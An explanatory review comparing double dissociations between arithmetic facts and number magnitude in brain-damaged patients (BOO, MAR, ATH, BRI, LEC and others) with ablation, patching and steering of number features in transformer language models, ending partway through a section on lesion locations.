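# Acalculia and the ablation of number features in language models: double dissociations compared

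## What are acalculia, a double dissociation and an ablation?

Acalculia is the loss of number or calculation ability after brain damage. Strokes, tumours, head injuries and some dementias can cause it. It differs from developmental dyscalculia, in which a child never acquires normal number skills. Some people with acalculia forget that seven times eight is fifty-six but can still pick the larger of two numbers, and others show roughly the reverse. Neuropsychologists, who study the mind through the effects of brain damage, see this contrast as a main reason to think that the brain uses different systems for memorized arithmetic and for sensing how big a number is.

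Researchers can now deliberately do something comparable with the language models behind chatbots. They find the parts of a model that carry information about numbers, remove or adjust them, and see which abilities fail. They call the removal an ablation.

### Acalculia

Duricy, Durisko and Fiez (2025), in *The role of the intraparietal sulcus in numeracy*, list everyday tasks that depend on number skills, such as reading a clock or a thermometer, paying for things and measuring ingredients. Many stroke survivors with acalculia report shame and a loss of independence. The condition is easy to miss because clinicians routinely test stroke patients for aphasia (the loss of language after brain damage), but the usual tests contain little arithmetic.

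Until the early twentieth century, physicians mostly regarded trouble with calculation as a by-product of aphasia. In 1908, Lewandowsky and Stadelmann described a patient who had great difficulty calculating, both on paper and mentally. According to von Gunten and Wertheimer (2000), in *A synoptic review of the concepts on acquired acalculia*, they attributed this to a weakened ability to picture written digits, not to a problem with language or general intelligence. The Swedish neurologist Salomon Henschen later named the disorder acalculia, in 1920 according to von Gunten and Wertheimer, or in 1925 according to Ardila and Rosselli (2002), in *Acalculia and Dyscalculia*. Ardila and Rosselli report that Henschen reviewed 305 published cases of calculation trouble after brain damage and added 67 patients of his own. Some of these people calculated badly with no evident language impairment.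 He concluded that arithmetic has its own anatomical basis, close to but separate from those of language and music.

In 1926 the German psychiatrist Hans Berger distinguished primary from secondary acalculia, a distinction clinicians still use. In primary acalculia, the damage affects number knowledge or calculation itself. In secondary acalculia, the person calculates badly because of another problem, such as with language, memory, reading or attention. Ardila and Rosselli (2019), in *Cognitive Rehabilitation of Acquired Calculation Disturbances*, describe a clear case of secondary acalculia in a 58-year-old woman with damage to the right side of the brain. She did oral arithmetic normally but scored 0 out of 20 on a written test. She neglected the left side of the page and could not keep track of the columns.

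Primary acalculia is the rarer kind, and some researchers have doubted that it exists. Berger found only 3 patients out of 18 whose difficulty he could not attribute to another deficit, and a later French group led by Henri Hécaen found no pure case among 183. Acalculia and aphasia tend to occur together, but either can occur without the other. Ardila and Rosselli's 2019 review cites a study of 98 people with left-hemisphere damage in which 19 had aphasia without acalculia and 6 had acalculia without aphasia.

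A wrong answer to 7 × 8 is therefore not enough to identify the cause. The person may have lost the fact, misread the digits, or known the answer but been unable to say it. Likewise, if a researcher damages a language model and it then gets a sum wrong, the error could have several causes.

Even the primary label is broad. Ardila and Rosselli use it for people who no longer understand how the number system is organized and may judge 97 larger than 112 because they compare the digits and ignore their places. Someone who has forgotten the times table but knows that 112 is larger has a quite different problem.

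### Facts, procedures and magnitude

Research on patients therefore divides arithmetic more finely. In *The componential nature of arithmetical cognition*, Dowker (2023) reviews evidence from patients, children and healthy adults and concludes that arithmetic consists of many components that can fail separately. Three of them matter most for a comparison with language models.

An arithmetic fact is a simple result that a person recalls from memory rather than works out. A typical test item is "7 × 8 = ?". *Arithmetisches Lernen in neurologischen Patienten*, a review of ways to retrain neurological patients in arithmetic, counts the multiplication tables and single-digit sums like 3 + 4 as facts, and treats rules such as "anything times zero is zero" as closely related.

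A procedure is the sequence of steps for solving a problem too large to answer from memory, including carrying, borrowing and laying out the columns. A test item might be "52 − 27, in writing". Someone who can no longer borrow correctly may subtract the smaller digit from the larger in each column and write 35 instead of 25, even though each single-digit subtraction is correct.

A magnitude judgment is any task that requires judging the size of a number. The simplest example is "Which is larger, 68 or 73?" Testers also ask people to mark where 33 belongs on a line from 1 to 100, or to choose the closest of several rough answers to a long sum. In number bisection, people name the number midway between two others, such as 15 for 11 and 19.

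A task does not always measure the ability it is meant to measure. Someone who can no longer recall 8 × 4 can still work it out by doubling 8 × 2, so they may score well on multiplication without recalling every fact. One patient in the retraining review got 98 percent of multiplications right but took up to 90 seconds on some, which is far too slow for recall. Testers therefore often record response times as well as errors.

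The same review describes two influential positions in the dispute over how closely arithmetic facts are tied to magnitude. In the model of Michael McCloskey and colleagues, a person converts every number they read or hear into a single abstract representation of its size, then uses that representation to calculate. In the triple-code model of Stanislas Dehaene and Laurent Cohen, a multiplication fact is a string of words that a person can recite without thinking of quantities, while comparing and estimating use a separate code in which numbers lie along a mental line. A person who loses magnitude should therefore struggle with multiplication on McCloskey's account, but could still know the times table on Dehaene and Cohen's. Researchers can test these predictions on patients if they have a disciplined way to describe what each patient has lost and kept.

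### Single and double dissociations

In a single dissociation, damage impairs one task and spares another. In a double dissociation, one case of damage impairs task A more than task B, and another impairs B more than A. Bates, Appelbaum and colleagues (2003), in *Quantifying Dissociations in Neuropsychological Research*, trace the idea to the French physician Bouillaud in 1825 and its first clear working definition to Hans-Lukas Teuber in 1955.

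Here are invented scores for two patients. Suppose that healthy people of the same age get about 98 percent on both tasks.

| | Multiplication facts | Choosing the larger of two numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Patient P | 35% | 97% |
| Patient Q | 94% | 60% |

On its own, Patient P's result is a single dissociation, because multiplication is severely impaired and comparison is intact. Patient Q shows the opposite pattern, so the two patients together show a double dissociation. Q's 60 percent on comparison is a worse result than 60 percent on multiplication would be, because guessing scores 50 percent on a choice between two numbers and close to zero on multiplication.

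Definitions of a double dissociation vary in strictness. Teuber required the two patients to have damage in different places. Davies (2010) points out in *Double Dissociation* that later researchers dropped this condition and looked only at the scores, because they cared more about the organization of the mind than about brain anatomy. Davies also discusses a looser version, in which each patient only has to do significantly better on one task than on the other, and neither has to perform normally on either task. This version suits most real cases, since brain damage seldom leaves an ability completely intact. Researchers disagree about how much any of these patterns proves about the underlying system.

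### The parts of a language model

A language model takes in text and predicts what comes next. Nearly all well-known models are transformers, neural networks that process text as a sequence of tokens. A token is a word, a piece of a word, or some or all of the digits of a number. Depending on the model, 56 may be a single token and 5,648 several. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and from then on works only with vectors.

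The vector for each token then passes through a stack of layers, and every layer reads it and adds something to it. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of methods for finding and changing the parts of language models, write what happens in one layer as two additions. With a rescaling step left out, they are:

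x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a score for every token that could come next.

The attention part consists of several attention heads that run in parallel. Each head copies selected information from earlier tokens to the current one. When a model completes "7 × 8 =", the vector at the equals sign at first contains no information about 7 or 8, and only attention can bring that information there.

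The MLP (multilayer perceptron) part works on one token at a time and consists of thousands of neurons. Each neuron computes a single value from the current vector, multiplies its own fixed output vector by that value, and adds the result to the stream. *Weight Patching* (2026) treats both heads and neurons as units that each contribute one term to a running sum. This makes a transformer convenient to damage, because an experimenter can remove one term and leave the others in place, at least until later layers react to the change.

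The information of interest is often spread across several heads or neurons. A model's activations are the values it computes on a given input, and a feature is a direction, subspace or unit in those activations that carries an identifiable piece of information. According to Zhang and colleagues, networks appear to store more features than they have neurons by giving each feature its own direction, nearly perpendicular to the rest. One neuron then responds to several unrelated features, so removing it harms all of them a little. To separate these directions, researchers often train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a list typically 16 to 128 times as long as the activation itself.

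### Ablation, patching and steering

The simplest ways to damage a model differ in what they replace the original value with. Suppose a neuron's value is 8 when the input is "7 × 8 =", 2 when it is "3 × 4 =", and 5 on average over a large sample of text.

Zero ablation sets the value to 0. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes an early use of it. Michel and colleagues switched off the 144 attention heads of BERT, an older transformer, one at a time and found that most contributed little to performance.

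Mean ablation sets the value to its average, here 5. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains how this differs from zero ablation for attention heads. A head's output is its average plus a part specific to the current input. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the input-specific part. Mean ablation is gentler because a value of 5 is ordinary for this neuron, while 0 may never occur in normal use.

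Replacement from another input puts the activation value 2 from "3 × 4 =" into the run on "7 × 8 =". This is called activation patching when the aim is to test what the value controls. *MURANO* (2026), a toolkit for such experiments, describes it as taking an activation from one input, inserting it at the same place while the model processes another, and measuring the change in the output. If the answer moves from 56 towards 12, the patched value carried information about which numbers to multiply.

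Removing a direction takes a little geometry. Let h be an activation and u a unit direction, that is, a vector of length 1. The dot product h·u measures how far h extends along u. Projecting the direction out means subtracting exactly that much:

h′ = h − (h·u)u

In two dimensions, if u = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1), then h·u = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. The part to subtract is therefore 2u = (1.2, 1.6), which leaves h′ = (0.8, −0.6). The dot product of h′ with u is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so nothing along u remains. A second activation, (3.2, 2.6), differs from h only along u, and its dot product with u is 4. Projecting out u turns it into (0.8, −0.6) as well. If u had carried the size of a number, with 2 for a smaller number and 4 for a larger one, later layers could no longer recover the difference from this vector. When a feature occupies a subspace of several dimensions, the same subtraction works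 for each of a set of mutually perpendicular directions that span it.

One subtraction is often not enough, because a later layer can write the missing component back. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) therefore applies the formula at every layer and every token position. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) does the same across all 80 layers of a model, in an experiment on a tendency to derail rather than on arithmetic. Removing the direction for that tendency cut derailed responses from 21 out of 50 to 9 in one half of the data and from 23 out of 50 to 5 in the other, so the direction mattered, but some of the behaviour survived without it. The experiment also included a run with a random direction removed. This is a random-lesion control, an ablation of equal size at a randomly chosen place, which shows how much harm any damage does.

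Steering adds a direction to an activation, whereas projection subtracts one. It changes the activation h to h + αv, where v is the chosen direction and α sets how much of it is added. Adding 3u to the activation (2, 1) gives (3.8, 3.4), which raises the dot product with u from 2 to 5 and leaves the part perpendicular to u unchanged. If u represents size, the model should now treat the number as larger than it is. This has no close parallel in brain damage, because a stroke may destroy someone's sense of how big 7 is but does not make 7 seem exactly as big as 12.

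### From patients to models

Ablated models are in some ways easier to study than patients with brain damage. The experimenter knows exactly what was removed and has the model's scores from before the ablation. The ablation is also reversible, so the experimenter can try many others on the same model. In a stroke, the blood vessels determine where the damage falls, researchers can't undo it to test a different lesion, and usually nobody has measured the patient's arithmetic beforehand.

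The two fields are linked by the question of whether removing number features from a model produces the pattern seen in patients. Showing this would take two ablations. After one, the model would get 7 × 8 wrong but still pick 73 as larger than 68. After the other, it would fail the comparison but still complete 7 × 8 with 56. Each impairment would also have to be much larger than one caused by a random ablation of the same size, and larger than a general loss of the ability to read or produce fluent text could explain.

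Finding such a pair in a language model would be evidence about why the human pattern exists. A language model has no parietal lobe, the part of the brain that studies of acalculia most often implicate, and it learned about numbers largely from text, not from seeing small groups of objects in infancy. If ablations could still impair facts and magnitude separately, the split would probably be due partly to the tasks themselves, and correspondingly less to the biology of the brain, since the times table is a list of associations to store and magnitude is an ordering to respect. Neuropsychologists could also use the model to test theories of acalculia with lesions they choose. They still would not know whether the model and the brain do arithmetic by the same means, because systems that work differently can show the same dissociation. A failure to find the pair would be harder to interpret,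 because facts and magnitude might share the same parts of the model, or the ablations might have missed the parts that matter.

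## Which patients lost arithmetic facts but kept magnitude, and which the reverse?

The closest real patients to the fictional P and Q are BOO and MAR, described by Stanislas Dehaene and Laurent Cohen in 1997, though no real pair shows the contrast as clearly. BOO had lost much of the times table but still knew how big numbers were. MAR knew that three times three is nine but thought that 3 falls midway between 4 and 8. Two earlier patients had shown the same pattern as BOO.

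### Rough answers without exact ones

In 1982 Elizabeth Warrington described DRC, a physician with damage towards the back of the left hemisphere after a blood vessel burst. McCloskey (1992), in *Cognitive mechanisms in numerical processing*, reports that DRC read and wrote numbers without difficulty, quickly picked the larger of two, and made sensible estimates of quantities like the height of an average English woman. On simple arithmetic he was much slower than healthy people and somewhat less accurate, even with problems as easy as 5 + 7. He said he often knew the approximate answer but no longer the exact one. He could still define all four operations and could solve 8 + 4 by counting up four from 8, so he did well without a time limit.

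Warrington concluded that knowledge of numbers is separate from knowledge of arithmetic and that, within arithmetic, stored facts are separate from an understanding of what the operations do. DRC's loss was mild compared with later cases, and most of the evidence for it comes from his response times.

Dehaene and Cohen's patient NAU, described in 1991, was far more impaired. *Verbal and Nonverbal Representations of Numbers in the Human Brain* (Dehaene, 2002) reports that he could not choose between 3, 4 and 5 as the answer to 2 + 2, yet was sure that the answer was less than 9. He had apparently lost the arithmetic fact but kept a sense of the answer's approximate size. The lesion had destroyed so much of his left hemisphere that, according to Discover's *A Head for Numbers*, his case gave little indication of where the surviving sense of magnitude might be.

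### Two routes to an answer

Dehaene and Cohen's triple-code model offers an explanation of such cases and implies that the opposite kind of patient should exist. In this model, a person can solve a problem like 4 + 2 in two ways. The direct route turns the digits into the words "four plus two" and completes the phrase from memory, like a line of a nursery rhyme. The indirect route turns each digit into a quantity, combines the quantities, and finds the word for the result.

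The route people use depends largely on what they practised at school. Children recite multiplication tables until the answers come automatically, but hardly anyone recites subtraction tables. Most adults should therefore recall 3 × 7 and work out 9 − 2 from the quantities. Many people can add by either route, because they have memorized the small sums and can also work them out, for instance by turning 6 + 5 into 6 + 4 + 1.

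Acalculia researchers came to use multiplication to test arithmetic facts and subtraction to test magnitude. Smaczny (2025) still follows this convention, contrasting recall of the small multiplication table with the calculation that more complex subtraction requires. But the convention rests on an assumption about how people usually solve these problems, which can be wrong. Cohen, Dehaene and colleagues (2000) acknowledge in *Language and calculation within the parietal lobe* that people may memorize some familiar subtractions and may work out or check some products. They claim only that the two operations rely on recall and on quantity to different degrees.

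If the model is right, damage to the direct route should impair multiplication and spare both subtraction and magnitude judgments. Damage to the quantity system should do the reverse.

### BOO and MAR

BOO had a stroke deep in the left hemisphere. According to Dehaene, it impaired arithmetic facts learned by rote, such as 3 × 3, along with the alphabet, nursery rhymes and prayers. BOO could still compare numbers, judge which were close to each other, and do simple additions and subtractions. Prayers have nothing to do with numbers, so their loss along with the times table suggests that BOO had stored both as fixed strings of words.

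MAR had Gerstmann's syndrome, which combines acalculia with trouble writing, left-right confusion, and difficulty identifying one's own fingers. He could read numbers aloud, write them to dictation, and count. He still knew 2 + 2 and 3 × 3, but he got 75 percent of simple subtractions and 78 percent of number bisections wrong.

MAR answered 3 − 1 with 3, and 6 − 3 with 7, a result larger than the number he started with. He also placed 3 midway between 4 and 8, which is outside the interval. Someone with only a blurred sense of magnitude might have said 5 or 7 instead of 6. Yet MAR did quite well when Dehaene and Cohen asked him for the middle of two letters, days of the week, months or musical notes. He evidently understood what "the middle" meant and could search a familiar sequence for it, but he failed when the sequence consisted of numbers.

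MAR kept some sense of magnitude, although the case is usually summarized as a complete loss of it. When he had to choose the larger of two numbers, the simplest magnitude judgment, he was wrong 16 percent of the time. That is poor for a task healthy adults find trivial, but random guessing would have produced 50 percent errors. If, as a rough model, he either knew the answer or guessed at random, he would have guessed on 32 percent of the trials and known the answer on the other 68 percent.

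Another reason to call the loss partial is that MAR failed when quantities came as digits or words but did much better with non-symbolic material, as Lemer, Dehaene and colleagues (2003) note in *Approximate quantities and exact number words*. He seems to have kept much of his sense of quantity but to have had trouble using it with written and spoken numbers. His multiplication was also imperfect, and Cohen and colleagues describe it only as better preserved than his subtraction.

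The extent of MAR's loss of quantity knowledge matters to the dispute between the triple-code model and McCloskey's. In McCloskey's model, even recalling a multiplication fact starts from an abstract representation of quantity, in which 5030 is five thousands and three tens. A patient who had lost that representation entirely could not recall 3 × 3, but one who had lost only part of it might, especially if the damage also affected a separate component for subtraction. MAR's case is therefore hard for McCloskey's model to explain but doesn't refute it. BOO's case fits both models, because both allow stored facts to be lost while knowledge of quantity survives.

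### More patients who lost facts

After strokes that left them unable to read words, two patients known as GOD and SMA gave wrong answers to written arithmetic problems only because they misread the digits. They might read 2 × 3 aloud as "two times five" and then answer ten, which is correct for the problem they had read. When someone else read the problem out, they answered correctly, so their arithmetic facts were intact. They had also kept magnitude, even for numbers they could not read aloud. Dehaene reports that neither made an error when pointing to the larger number in 44 pairs of two-digit numbers, though they misread about 90 percent of the same pairs.

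Cohen and Dehaene (1996) found a related dissociation in a single patient whose stroke had cut part of the connection between the hemispheres. When the digits 5 and 6 appeared in the left visual field, so that only the right hemisphere received them, the patient could decide that 5 was smaller but could not read the digits aloud or add them.

In their 2000 paper, Cohen and colleagues could largely separate lost facts from lost access because they tested their patient, ATH, both aloud and in writing. ATH, a 55-year-old woman with aphasia after a left-hemisphere stroke, had great trouble with number words. She misread half of the numerals she had to say aloud, and when asked how many eggs are in a dozen, she said "sixteen" while writing 12. Shown the numeral 1998, the year at the time, she replied that "it is now", but that she couldn't say it.

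Her magnitude judgments with digits were nearly flawless. She decided whether each of 176 two-digit numbers was larger or smaller than 55 without an error, taking about 0.8 seconds on average. She made two errors in comparing 86 pairs of numerals. Reading values off an unmarked 7-centimetre scale, she was within 3 millimetres on average. She got 14 of 16 number bisection items right, and both times she erred, she gave the difference between the two numbers instead of their midpoint.

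Cohen and colleagues then gave her the same 36 pairs of single digits to add, subtract and multiply. When she heard the problems and answered aloud, she got 27 multiplications, 12 additions and 3 subtractions wrong. The spoken test overstated her difficulty with arithmetic, since she sometimes held up the right number of fingers while saying the wrong word. On the written test she made one error in addition and one in subtraction, but got 17 of the 36 multiplications wrong. Products tend to be larger than differences, so the researchers also gave her subtractions with the same answers as the multiplications. She again made one error. She often said she was guessing at the multiplications, but her wrong answers tended to be larger when the correct product was larger, which suggests she knew roughly how big it should be.

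ATH could still subtract, but slowly. She took five minutes over 36 subtractions, or about eight seconds each. During a brain scan, she judged whether the answers to printed problems were right, with each problem visible for only 2.5 seconds. She made 34 percent errors on subtraction and 18 percent on multiplication, the reverse of her usual pattern. Cohen and colleagues attribute this to the time limit, which is plausible. If so, she had kept subtraction only in a laborious form.

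She may also have found some answers by counting. The researchers concede that they cannot rule this out, because they did not record response times for each problem. They reply that counting still requires an understanding of quantity, because to solve 7 − 2 by counting up from 2, a person has to know where to start, when to stop, and that the number of steps is the answer. MAR could count easily but still could not subtract.

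BRI is the best-documented case of lost arithmetic facts, because Lemer and colleagues gave her a wide range of magnitude tasks and compared her with 31 healthy people. She was a 45-year-old former secretary with aphasia and signs of semantic dementia, a degenerative disease that erodes knowledge of what words and objects mean. She got 42 of 54 single-digit multiplications wrong, or 78 percent, compared with 17 percent of subtractions and 9 percent of additions. On subtractions with answers as large as the products, such as 80 − 8, her error rate was about 7 percent.

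BRI's processing of magnitude was close to normal, though slow. She was as accurate as the healthy group at judging whether two clouds of dots, shown one after the other, together contained more dots than a third. When she had to choose the closer of two wrong answers to a sum of larger digits, her error rate was 5 percent, compared with 32.5 percent when she had to recognize the exact answer to the same kind of sum. She could also name very small numbers of dots at a glance, an ability called subitizing. Beyond three dots, where people have to count, she took four times as long per dot as the healthy group.

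In about 60 percent of her multiplication errors, she gave the correct sum instead of the product, answering 4 × 5 with nine. Someone who had forgotten what the multiplication sign means could make the same error. That cannot explain everything, because the other 40 percent of her errors were not sums, and she did get some products right. She may have fallen back on addition when she could not recall a product. Still, her 78 percent is probably not a pure measure of forgotten facts.

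### What the dementias add

BRI is one of a small group of patients who lost their number abilities gradually. Pesenti, Seron and Vanderlinden tested BB, a patient with early dementia whose multiplication was severely impaired, addition moderately and subtraction only slightly. Lemer and colleagues give BB's error rates as 57, 33 and 8 percent, respectively. They also discuss IH, who had severe semantic dementia but had kept an understanding of number. IH got 27 percent of multiplications and 5 percent of subtractions wrong, and could still bisect intervals, compare numerals and compare sets of dots.

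Cappelletti (2005) followed a patient with semantic dementia over time and found that the patient still understood arithmetic concepts well when other conceptual knowledge was severely impaired.

The times table does not always decline along with language. Zamarian, Karner and colleagues (2006), in *Knowing 7 x 8, but not the meaning of 'elephant'*, point out that some people with semantic dementia can still recall multiplication facts. This fits fairly well with the idea that these facts are memorized as phrases, since a person can recite a phrase without knowing what its words mean. It also implies that "verbal" is too loose a name for what these patients lose, because both BOO, who could no longer recite, and people with semantic dementia, who forget meanings, may count as having a language problem.

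### More patients who lost magnitude

There is less evidence for the reverse pattern, in which patients keep arithmetic facts but lose magnitude. Margarete Delazer and Thomas Benke described one candidate, JG, in *Arithmetic facts without meaning* (1997). According to Lemer and colleagues, JG made only 8 percent errors on simple multiplication but seemed not to understand the numbers or the operations involved. The case is stronger evidence that facts can survive independently than that JG had lost magnitude, because failing to understand what an operation does is different from failing to judge how big 7 is.

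Lemer and colleagues' second patient, LEC, is a better test. She was a 76-year-old retired midwife with Gerstmann's syndrome after bleeding in the left parietal lobe. Her multiplication was normal, with 3 errors in 54 problems (6 percent), and she made no errors on addition. On subtraction she got 10 of 54 wrong (19 percent), compared with an average of 2 percent for healthy people. Like MAR, she sometimes gave an answer larger than the starting number or equal to it, such as 8 for 7 − 1 and 9 for 9 − 1. Healthy people find multiplication slightly harder than subtraction, so difficulty alone doesn't explain why LEC did worse on subtraction.

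LEC's subtraction was much better than MAR's, but her magnitude judgments were worse. She performed at chance when comparing clouds of dots, even when one had 72 dots and the other 36. She was also severely impaired with digits. Most healthy people recognize one, two or three dots at a glance, taking only about 24 milliseconds longer for each extra dot. LEC took 540 milliseconds longer for each, as if she were counting. When the dots appeared for only half a second, too short a time to count them, she sometimes answered "two" to a single dot.

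LEC at first refused to do the approximation task, saying she was utterly unable to. When she did try it, she reported working out each exact sum and then checking which of the two offered answers was nearer. Her response times are consistent with this account, since she took 1.4 seconds longer to pick a rough answer than an exact one. She made few errors, so her error rate alone would have suggested that approximation was intact.

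Lemer and colleagues themselves raise the main doubt about LEC. She had simultanagnosia, a visual disorder in which a person sees the parts of a scene but cannot combine them into a whole, and this may well have contributed to her failure with large clouds of dots. It explains less well her trouble with digits, or her slowness in approximating sums that looked almost the same as the exact ones. She also scored 19 out of 30 on a general test of mental function, so her difficulties were not limited to numbers.

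### How complete is each half?

The table below gives error rates reported by Dehaene, Cohen and colleagues, and Lemer and colleagues for the best-described patients. ATH's arithmetic scores come from the written test.

| Patient | Multiplication | Subtraction | Choosing the larger number |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOO | severely impaired | largely spared | intact |
| ATH | 47% | 3% | 2% |
| BRI | 78% | 17% | normal |
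| MAR | better than subtraction | 75% | 16% |
| LEC | 6% | 19% | severely impaired with digits, at chance with dots |

The evidence in the upper three rows is stronger. These patients lost much of their ability to multiply but judged magnitude normally or nearly so, and the same pattern has appeared after strokes in different places and in degenerative disease. The evidence in the lower rows depends on MAR and LEC, whose deficits differ. MAR was very bad at subtraction and bisection but only moderately bad at comparison, and he did much better with non-symbolic material. LEC was very bad at comparison in every format but subtracted correctly four times out of five.

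Together, the cases of MAR and LEC are good evidence that knowledge of arithmetic facts can survive serious damage to the understanding of magnitude. They don't show that the facts can survive a total loss of that understanding, because both patients still had some grasp of magnitude.

### Do the scores reveal systems or only operations?

The contrast between BOO and MAR is partly a contrast between multiplication and subtraction. Reading it as a contrast between facts and magnitude assumes that, before their strokes, the patients recalled products from memory but calculated differences. McCloskey and his colleagues took a simpler view, that each operation has its own process and damage can destroy any one of them. Cohen and colleagues describe this as the main alternative to their own view. On McCloskey's view, BOO lost the process for multiplication and MAR lost the one for subtraction,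 and we could conclude nothing about words and quantities from the contrast.

Several patients lend some support to this objection. DRC compared numbers rapidly and accurately but had trouble with simple subtraction as well as addition, so intact magnitude did not guarantee normal subtraction. *The residual calculation abilities of a patient with severe aphasia* describes a patient who understood numbers well and had relatively intact addition and subtraction, but severely impaired multiplication and division. With larger numbers, however, she could not borrow, and took the smaller digit from the larger in each column, as children often do. Her subtraction was only partly spared because subtraction consists of more than one skill.

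Lemer and colleagues answered the objection by testing abilities beyond the four operations. On the triple-code model, a patient who loses multiplication should still be good at estimating and at comparing dots, while one who loses subtraction should be bad at both. There would be no particular reason to expect this if each operation simply had its own process. BRI and LEC both followed the predicted pattern across approximation, subitizing and comparison.

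Two patients are weak evidence, because if magnitude were equally likely to fail alongside either operation, both would fit the prediction by chance a quarter of the time. But BOO, MAR, ATH and IH also fit it. One weakness is that Dehaene, Cohen and their collaborators studied BOO, MAR, ATH, BRI and LEC, and chose the tests with the theory in mind. A different group studied IH, so that case is more valuable than its modest scores alone would make it.

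In 2000, Cohen and colleagues also described two patterns of impairment that would contradict their model, in which addition can use either recall or quantity. The first is a selective loss of addition. Under this model, a patient who has lost addition must have trouble with both recall and quantity, so multiplication or subtraction should suffer too. The second is impaired multiplication and subtraction with relatively preserved addition.

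A year later, van Harskamp and Cipolotti published a paper that seems to contain the first of these forbidden patterns. Each of its three patients had a deficit in only one operation, and for one patient that operation was addition. Alameda Bailén lists the paper among the evidence that different operations depend on different processes. The patient with the addition deficit fits McCloskey's view easily, but fits the triple-code model only if something other than the two routes caused the deficit.

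One possible defence is that a patient who fails at addition may be carrying out the wrong operation. BRI often added when she should have multiplied, and a patient with the opposite habit would answer 3 + 4 with 12 and appear to have lost addition while the facts and quantities behind it were intact. Testing this defence would require looking at the wrong answers. The patient would be a poor counterexample if most were products, but the prediction would have failed if they were scattered. Lemer and colleagues suggest that BRI and LEC did well at addition because there are several ways to solve an addition problem, which makes an isolated loss of addition harder to explain.

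The second forbidden pattern has nearly appeared too, in patient BRI. Addition was her best operation, her subtraction was clearly worse than that of healthy people, and her multiplication was severely impaired. But the gap between her addition and subtraction was too small to be statistically reliable, so she doesn't break the rule. Cohen and colleagues had observed that addition fell between the other two operations in the patients they reviewed. BRI and LEC show that it need not, since addition was the best operation for both.

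Other cases support the split between operations but do not establish its cause. *Does the left inferior parietal lobule contribute to multiplication facts?* describes a man with a severe deficit in multiplication and division facts whose recall of addition and subtraction facts was entirely normal. On the triple-code model, he had lost memorized phrases but could still calculate from quantities, while on McCloskey's model, he had lost the processes for two of the four operations. His arithmetic scores alone cannot show which model is right.

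The case for separate systems is therefore stronger when it rests on dot comparison rather than subtraction. BRI compared dots normally while LEC performed at chance, and this contrast is better evidence about magnitude than the difference between 17 and 19 percent errors in subtraction.

### Magnitude and order can separate

Even a direct test of magnitude may also measure knowledge of order. The number 5 stands for a quantity, as in five apples, and it also has a place in a sequence, after 4 and before 6. Larger numbers normally come later in the sequence, so most tests do not distinguish the two kinds of knowledge. In *When knowing that 3 is smaller than 5 doesn't tell you that...*, Turconi and Seron describe a patient with Gerstmann's syndrome after damage to both parietal lobes. The patient's knowledge of quantity was largely preserved, but the patient had trouble with the order of numbers.

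Chen, Xu and colleagues (2014) found a similar pattern in a Chinese patient who also had Gerstmann's syndrome. The patient had lost much of the knowledge of the order of numerals, but knowledge of the quantities they stand for was relatively well preserved, as in the other case.

Number bisection is especially hard to interpret because a person could find the midpoint either by using the sizes of the two numbers or by counting inward from both. *Non-spatial neglect for the mental number line* discusses evidence that people whose midpoints are consistently too large may have defective memory for sequences, including non-spatial ones. A bad bisection score could therefore reflect a problem with order, or with holding the numbers in mind, rather than with magnitude.

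MAR's bisection errors are hard to explain this way, because he could count and could find the middle of two letters or two months. He had apparently kept his knowledge of sequences but lost much of his ability to use quantity, while Turconi and Seron's patient showed roughly the opposite. Nobody gave the two patients the same tests, so the contrast only suggests a second double dissociation, within what most studies treat as a single sense of magnitude. MAR's knowledge of sequences could also explain why he got 84 percent correct on comparison, since someone who knows that 8 comes after 5 can pick 8 as the larger without any sense of how much eight is. That method doesn't work for comparing two clouds of dots, the task on which LEC could only guess.

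## Which brain damage goes with each deficit?

Trouble with magnitude judgments tends to follow damage to the intraparietal sulcus, a groove in the parietal lobe of each hemisphere, although some people with damage there judge magnitude normally. Patients can lose arithmetic facts after damage to any of several parts of the left hemisphere. In some of these patients, the left angular gyrus, the region most often linked to arithmetic facts, is intact, but a stroke has cut fibres that connect it to other regions.

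### The standard map

Most researchers test the map proposed in *Three parietal circuits for number processing*, which Dehaene, Cohen and two colleagues published in 2003. It assigns number skills to three parts of the parietal lobe. The intraparietal sulcus of both hemispheres represents quantity. The left angular gyrus, a fold of cortex in the lower parietal lobe, supports facts stored as words. A region at the back of the upper parietal lobe in both hemispheres directs attention along the mental number line. Duricy and colleagues describe this region as the most speculative part of the proposal.

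Most of the evidence for the intraparietal sulcus comes from functional MRI, which uses changes in blood oxygen as a sign of neural activity. The sulcus becomes active on both sides of the brain when healthy people compare digits or clouds of dots, and the right side often responds more strongly than the left when they compare dots. The evidence for the attention region also comes largely from scans. According to *The brain lateralization and development of math functions* (2023), activity in its right half during addition and subtraction increases as children grow up, probably because they use more visual and spatial attention.

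Both lesions and scans link the angular gyrus to multiplication. Several patients lost the ability to multiply after damage in or near it. *Reduction but no shift in brain activation after arithmetic learning in children* (2018) summarizes training studies in which healthy adults drilled hard multiplications. With practice, activity fell in the intraparietal sulcus and frontal lobes and rose in the left angular gyrus. But a region can be active during a task without being necessary for it, so lesions are a stricter test of the link than scans.

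Studies comparing left-sided and right-sided brain damage only loosely support linking different number deficits to different brain areas. Duricy and colleagues describe a study by Dellatolas and colleagues of 56 people with left-sided damage and 24 with right-sided damage. The left-sided group did worse at counting and calculating, while the right-sided group had the most trouble with estimation and number lines. Rosselli and Ardila compared 41 people with left-sided damage and 21 with right-sided damage. The left-sided group had more trouble reading numbers and doing combined operations, but the groups did not reliably differ in comparing magnitudes. Comparing hemispheres also can't separate the effects of damage to the angular gyrus from those of damage to the sulcus above it, because each hemisphere contains both.

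### BOO's lesion and MAR's

Neither BOO's nor MAR's brain damage fits the standard map neatly. On that map, BOO's damage should have been in the left angular gyrus and MAR's in the intraparietal sulcus of one or both hemispheres.

BOO's stroke, deep in the left hemisphere, spared the angular gyrus. Dehaene and Cohen inferred that circuits below the cortex help store and recall memorized phrases, which would explain why BOO lost prayers along with the times table. But many fibres pass through this part of the brain on their way to the cortex, so the stroke might instead have disconnected healthy regions. BOO's test scores are compatible with both explanations.

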